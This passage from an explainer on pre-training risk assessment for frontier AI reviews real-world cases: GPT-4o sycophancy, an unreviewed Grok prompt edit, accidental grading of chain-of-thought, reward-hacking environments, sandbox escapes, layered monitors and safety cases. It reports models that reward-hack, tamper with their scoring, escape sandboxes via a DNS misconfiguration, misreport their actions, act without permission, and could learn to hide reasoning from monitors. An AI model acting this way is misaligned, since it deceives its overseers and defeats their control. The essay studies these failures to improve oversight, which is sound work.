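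OpenAI ran automated tests of the combined model's ability and behaviour, and safety tests that were mostly about malicious users. Experts spent time talking to the model, and a small number of ordinary users tried it. But no test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against good test results and users who liked the model, and released it.

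The trial with a few users was a staged release, but it missed the fault because OpenAI measured ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the model. People often like flattery, so the fault improved these results. A larger or longer trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. As with CrowdStrike's validator, the check relied on the same assumption as the change, in this case that an answer people like is a good one.

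OpenAI recognised the problem from user feedback and its own monitoring in the two days after the full release. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

An assessor who had asked before training what sort of answer gets a thumbs-up would have had a fair chance of naming flattery, though this is easier to say in hindsight. Finding out how much weight the ratings could safely be given in training required training the model and measuring its sycophancy. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy, and says it will block a launch over behaviour problems even if the only evidence is its testers' judgement.

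### Audits that gave no warning

Anthropic had described milder forms of the recklessness and biased reasoning that its models showed in the 2026 cyber incidents. In a business exercise, Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for joining a price-fixing scheme after calling the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running processes for users' passwords and other credentials.

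Even so, Anthropic writes that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The auditors were in much the same position as the Danish engineers who knew the condenser could freeze but not how often.

Two of Anthropic's later experiments suggest why an ordinary audit might miss this. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during its incident, one result at a time. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real than Mythos 5 had been during its task. An auditor who tested the model's judgement with short, separate questions could therefore have been reassured.

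The other experiment involved an internal research model that had stopped its attack once it identified its target as real. When researchers restarted it from various points in the incident, it usually carried on attacking. The original run alone would have made the model seem more careful than it was.

Anthropic also searched its training data for what had made Mythos 5 reason this way and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in some training runs but didn't become more common as they went on, and the newest models showed less of it. Assessing risk beforehand requires a specific change to examine, but in this case even people who knew the outcome couldn't identify which change was responsible.

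The company has added tests aimed at these faults, including a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by going outside its permitted targets. It expects that other gaps remain. It has also given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

### Changes that nobody reviewed

On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. The chatbot then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and users noticed within hours. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, monitor its answers around the clock and stop employees from changing prompts without a review.

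A reviewer would very likely have rejected that edit, but one person at xAI could put an edit into use without review. Better reviews would therefore not have helped.

OpenAI accidentally broke its own policy against grading its models' "chain of thought", the reasoning that many of them write out before they answer. Its staff monitor this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The policy exists because, if training also rewards the reasoning, a model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving. In 2026 a new automated system detected such grading in some training runs, according to OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. OpenAI had already released the affected models, which included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster ones.

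OpenAI then tested for damage by checking whether the automated graders gave different scores when they had access to the reasoning, and whether monitors had become worse at using that reasoning to detect misbehaviour. It found no clear harm, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

OpenAI showed a draft of its account to outside researchers. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judges that the tests remove about 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models. It also describes what they could have missed. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 1 out of every 1,000 attempts that an affected grader saw, and the grader marked those attempts down. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the share of all attempts involved would be:

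0.015 × 0.001 = 15 in a million

If the training run used ten trillion tokens, which Redwood thinks possible, 15 in a million would still be about 150 million tokens. Redwood prints a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake, but its point still holds, because 150 million tokens might be enough to teach the model not to mention power without affecting anything OpenAI measured. Redwood thinks it unlikely, perhaps 3%, that the training suppressed this sort of evidence.

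Inspection has a clear advantage over testing here because a program can check, before a training run starts, whether the setup lets a grader read the model's reasoning. After the run, researchers have to look for thoughts missing from the finished model's reasoning, and they may never be sure whether there are any. OpenAI already had a policy on this but lacked a reliable way to check that its training runs followed it.

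Anthropic made the same mistake. According to Redwood, graders could see the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic traced its problem to several misconfigurations in code that had become untidy over time and has added technical measures to make a repeat less likely.

### A month without changes

Anthropic's largest review examined the reinforcement learning environments its models were learning from. An environment consists of a task and a way of scoring it. The model attempts the task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the scoring has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it, which is known as reward hacking. For example, a model asked to repair a program might get full marks by deleting the test that the program fails.

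In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even on tasks that had no reviewer, a habit it had apparently picked up from tasks that did. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a version of the model from three days earlier, changed the environments and resumed training. A developer that keeps saved versions can easily undo this sort of change if someone notices it in time. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, however, Anthropic didn't detect the tendency to exploit loopholes until late in training.

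In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software that ran them, asked the owners of each environment to test and repair it, and set up a new review. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix. The problems ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks, so not all of them were dangerous. No flagged environment could go back into training until it was repaired and passed a new certification.

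The review came too late for any model that had already trained on these environments, but for the next training run it was an assessment made before the change. It also indicates how much the earlier process had let through. In that process, automated monitors flagged suspicious environments and people decided what to do about them. Reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and accepts that some bad environments escape detection altogether.

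Anthropic tested whether such flaws matter by training a large model on 80 of its real environments that had loopholes. Monitors had caught models exploiting some of these loopholes during training, and reviewers had found others by inspection. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. It also tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on making biological weapons to please a grader. Before this training, the model did nothing as bad, and neither did the released models that Anthropic tested.

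The experiment makes it more plausible that the April review removed something harmful, but it doesn't measure how much, because all 80 environments had loopholes and most environments in normal training presumably don't. Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents and that gaps in that control contributed to the incidents that happened. It can't prove either, since it has no comparable model trained without the review.

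After the July incidents, Anthropic also paused its riskier environments for several weeks while it built a live monitor for them. When it described the work at the end of August, most training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a person to examine them.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI scrapped the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the new model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

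The tests covered both problems, and OpenAI could compare the model with an earlier version. It's usually easier to show that a model has become more deceptive than to decide how much deception is acceptable. Acting on the result also served OpenAI's interest in a good product. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the cancellation as a normal business decision because the model wouldn't have been good for users. In April 2025, by contrast, the commercial evidence had favoured the faulty update.

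### Fifteen minutes to an alarm

In another case that September, a model got out of its restricted environment during training. It exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns web names into network addresses, to query a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person started looking at the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Staff could therefore investigate while the training run was still going. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

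The monitoring works in layers. First, small detectors look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. Other models then read its reasoning and tool use. If something still looks wrong, an AI agent reads the full transcript and decides whether to call a person. When OpenAI replayed its records of the July intrusion through this system, it raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

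That is a big improvement if somebody acts on the alarm. Staff had also received an alert in June, but they let the evaluation continue. The replay is also a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had expanded the system after the July incident. Even if both cases count as fair trials, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a record without failures gives only a three-in-four chance that the monitors will catch the next case.

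An alarm's usefulness also depends on what the model can do before someone responds. In this case, the model consulted a chatbot during the 18 minutes. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but by then the file had reached millions of computers.

| Change or training run | Review beforehand | Test or monitoring afterwards | What found the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No risk assessment described; staff tested each adjustment separately | Automated tests, expert trials and a trial with some users | User feedback and monitoring after full release |
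| Edit to Grok's instructions, May 2025 | None, because the editor bypassed it | None described | Users |
| Training of Claude Mythos Preview, February 2026 | Automated checks of environments | Monitoring during training | Staff who noticed odd notes and disclaimers |
| Anthropic's training environments, up to April 2026 | Automated checks, with people ruling on the flags | Monitoring during training | A review of environments already in use |
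| OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning | A policy against it, which the runs broke unnoticed | No clear harm found in tests after the discovery | An automated search of past training runs |
| Claude models in the cyber incidents | No responsible change identified | Audits before release, which gave no warning of this severity | Searches of evaluation transcripts |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None described | Alignment tests before release | Those tests |
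| OpenAI's training run with a network gap, September 2026 | None described | Live monitoring | The monitor, within 15 minutes |

None of the published accounts of these cases describes a full written risk assessment done before training, so the cases can't show what share of the faults such an assessment would have caught. They do give some idea of what each kind of check is good at. Testers found the misbehaviour they set out to measure, while inspection turned up loopholes and wrong settings that could have been hard to trace from a finished model's behaviour.

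### What OpenAI wants shown before a run continues

In August 2026, OpenAI began asking for more evidence before training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run while it did smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI gave its safety and alignment research priority in the move to more secure environments.

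On 28 September, OpenAI went further with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI proposes applying the idea earlier, during training.

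The guidelines ask for evidence on three subjects, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out.

For alignment, people and AI agents should check the training data. Graders should penalise attempts to exploit a task, but shouldn't be able to see the model's reasoning. Developers should track whether the model can tell when it is being tested, and set thresholds in advance that would block further training.

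To test containment, the team should use saved versions of the model from the current run to attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach, then fix any weaknesses they find. These attacks need their own safety analysis.

A live monitoring system should miss as few harmful actions as possible, alert someone on call and pause the run automatically. Developers should store transcripts so that nobody, including the model, can alter them.

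Most of these items match a fault that had already happened. A check on what graders can see would have prevented the accidental grading of reasoning, and an attack on the network restrictions might have found the gap in September. The argument can't be made entirely on paper, because much of the evidence comes from testing earlier versions of the model. A long training run becomes a series of changes, and the tests after each stage serve as the risk assessment for the next.

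According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's guidelines also call for a record of the reasons not to go ahead, through written dissents and "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. The guidelines cover the ability to return to an earlier version and the risks that remain after precautions, too.

The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. The guidelines don't cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company.

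By November, OpenAI had a procedure for those stages too. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff and release to the public, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust the model's alignment. It now thinks developers should train their most advanced models with no live internet access.

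Mowshowitz would welcome full use of the guidelines, but doubts that they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries about relying on a list of risks, and objects that OpenAI doesn't count an attempt as an incident if something prevents it or the model stops trying. Chemical plants have the same problem with near misses. A company that records only completed escapes will learn later than it could have that a model is trying to escape.

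### Who checks the case

OpenAI's research lead, head of safety and chief scientist all have to approve the safety case. Above them are an internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees safety and security. But OpenAI writes only that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group makes recommendations about safeguards for deployment, which the company's leadership can reject.

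Outsiders started to see more in November. On the 16th, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to work inside the company for limited periods. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz goes through the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people there for four months, to examine whether training has encouraged models to work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
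- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of the company's alignment tests, with access to its safety-case documents.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo will publish two reports on these investigations. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

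The main criticism is that the new terms fall short of Altman's promise in September that outside evaluators would get the same access as employees. The evaluators won't have access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. METR had proposed a much broader survey of misalignment. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is roughly what NRC inspectors do when they sample maintenance jobs. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access.

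Mowshowitz still thinks the agreements are better than nothing, and no law forced OpenAI to sign them. An outsider with even limited access can improve the evidence. After Redwood read the draft about the accidental grading, OpenAI added answers to all of Redwood's most important questions. Redwood points out that the published evidence would still not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing it selectively.

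David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned at the start of October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he believes AI companies need the redundant protections of nuclear plants and busy airports, so that one human error can't cause a disaster. In a passage from his resignation essay that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson argues that new rules and laws won't be enough without a change of culture. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's argument fits what happened at the Surry reactors, where planners consulted the required chart without knowing how little it covered.

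Other developers have had partial equivalents. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy of that year, which called for an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind's internal councils were to approve a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and now publishes risk reports. METR reviewed one of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which Redwood recommends as an example for other companies.

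METR's agreement with Anthropic is less restrictive than Apollo's with OpenAI in one respect, because employees may share confidential information with the investigators. But METR is examining incidents that have already happened, and neither company has given an outsider the power to stop the next training run.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A reactor operator can estimate how much risk a three-day pump outage adds because the industry has long records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail.

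OpenAI has no comparable records for its safeguards. Suppose a model escapes its sandbox in 1 training run out of 100, and the monitor misses 1 escape in 100. If the two failures are independent, a model escapes unnoticed in 1 run out of 10,000. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at making its behaviour look harmless. If the monitor misses half of such a model's escapes, the rate is 1 in 200, which is fifty times higher. Mythos 5 has already shown that this can happen, since its claims to be in a simulation would have misled a monitor that read its reasoning.

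Unlike a pump under maintenance, a model can become better at escaping with each stage of training, so last month's escape rate may not apply now. OpenAI has its strongest models attack the sandbox, which partly addresses this problem because the attackers improve along with the model inside. These attacks can reveal a weakness, but a month without a successful escape gives only a rough idea of the risk in the next month.

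In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Austin Long, a doctoral student researching safety at the University of York, explains that engineers begin a safety case by drawing a boundary around the system they're responsible for. They then state the conditions in which it will operate and show that the risk is acceptable under those conditions. Long argues that it isn't clear how to apply these methods to advanced AI, or whether they work there, because applying them immediately raises unsolved scientific questions.

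An engineer can name the vessel, the gas and the highest pressure for the relief valve in the first example, but nobody can list everything that people will ask a general-purpose model to do. Training is easier to describe than public use because the developer chooses the tasks and controls the network. A safety case for training may therefore be more achievable than one for release, as long as the model stays inside its sandbox. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox and reached another company's systems, which would have been outside the scope of a safety case that covered only the sandbox.
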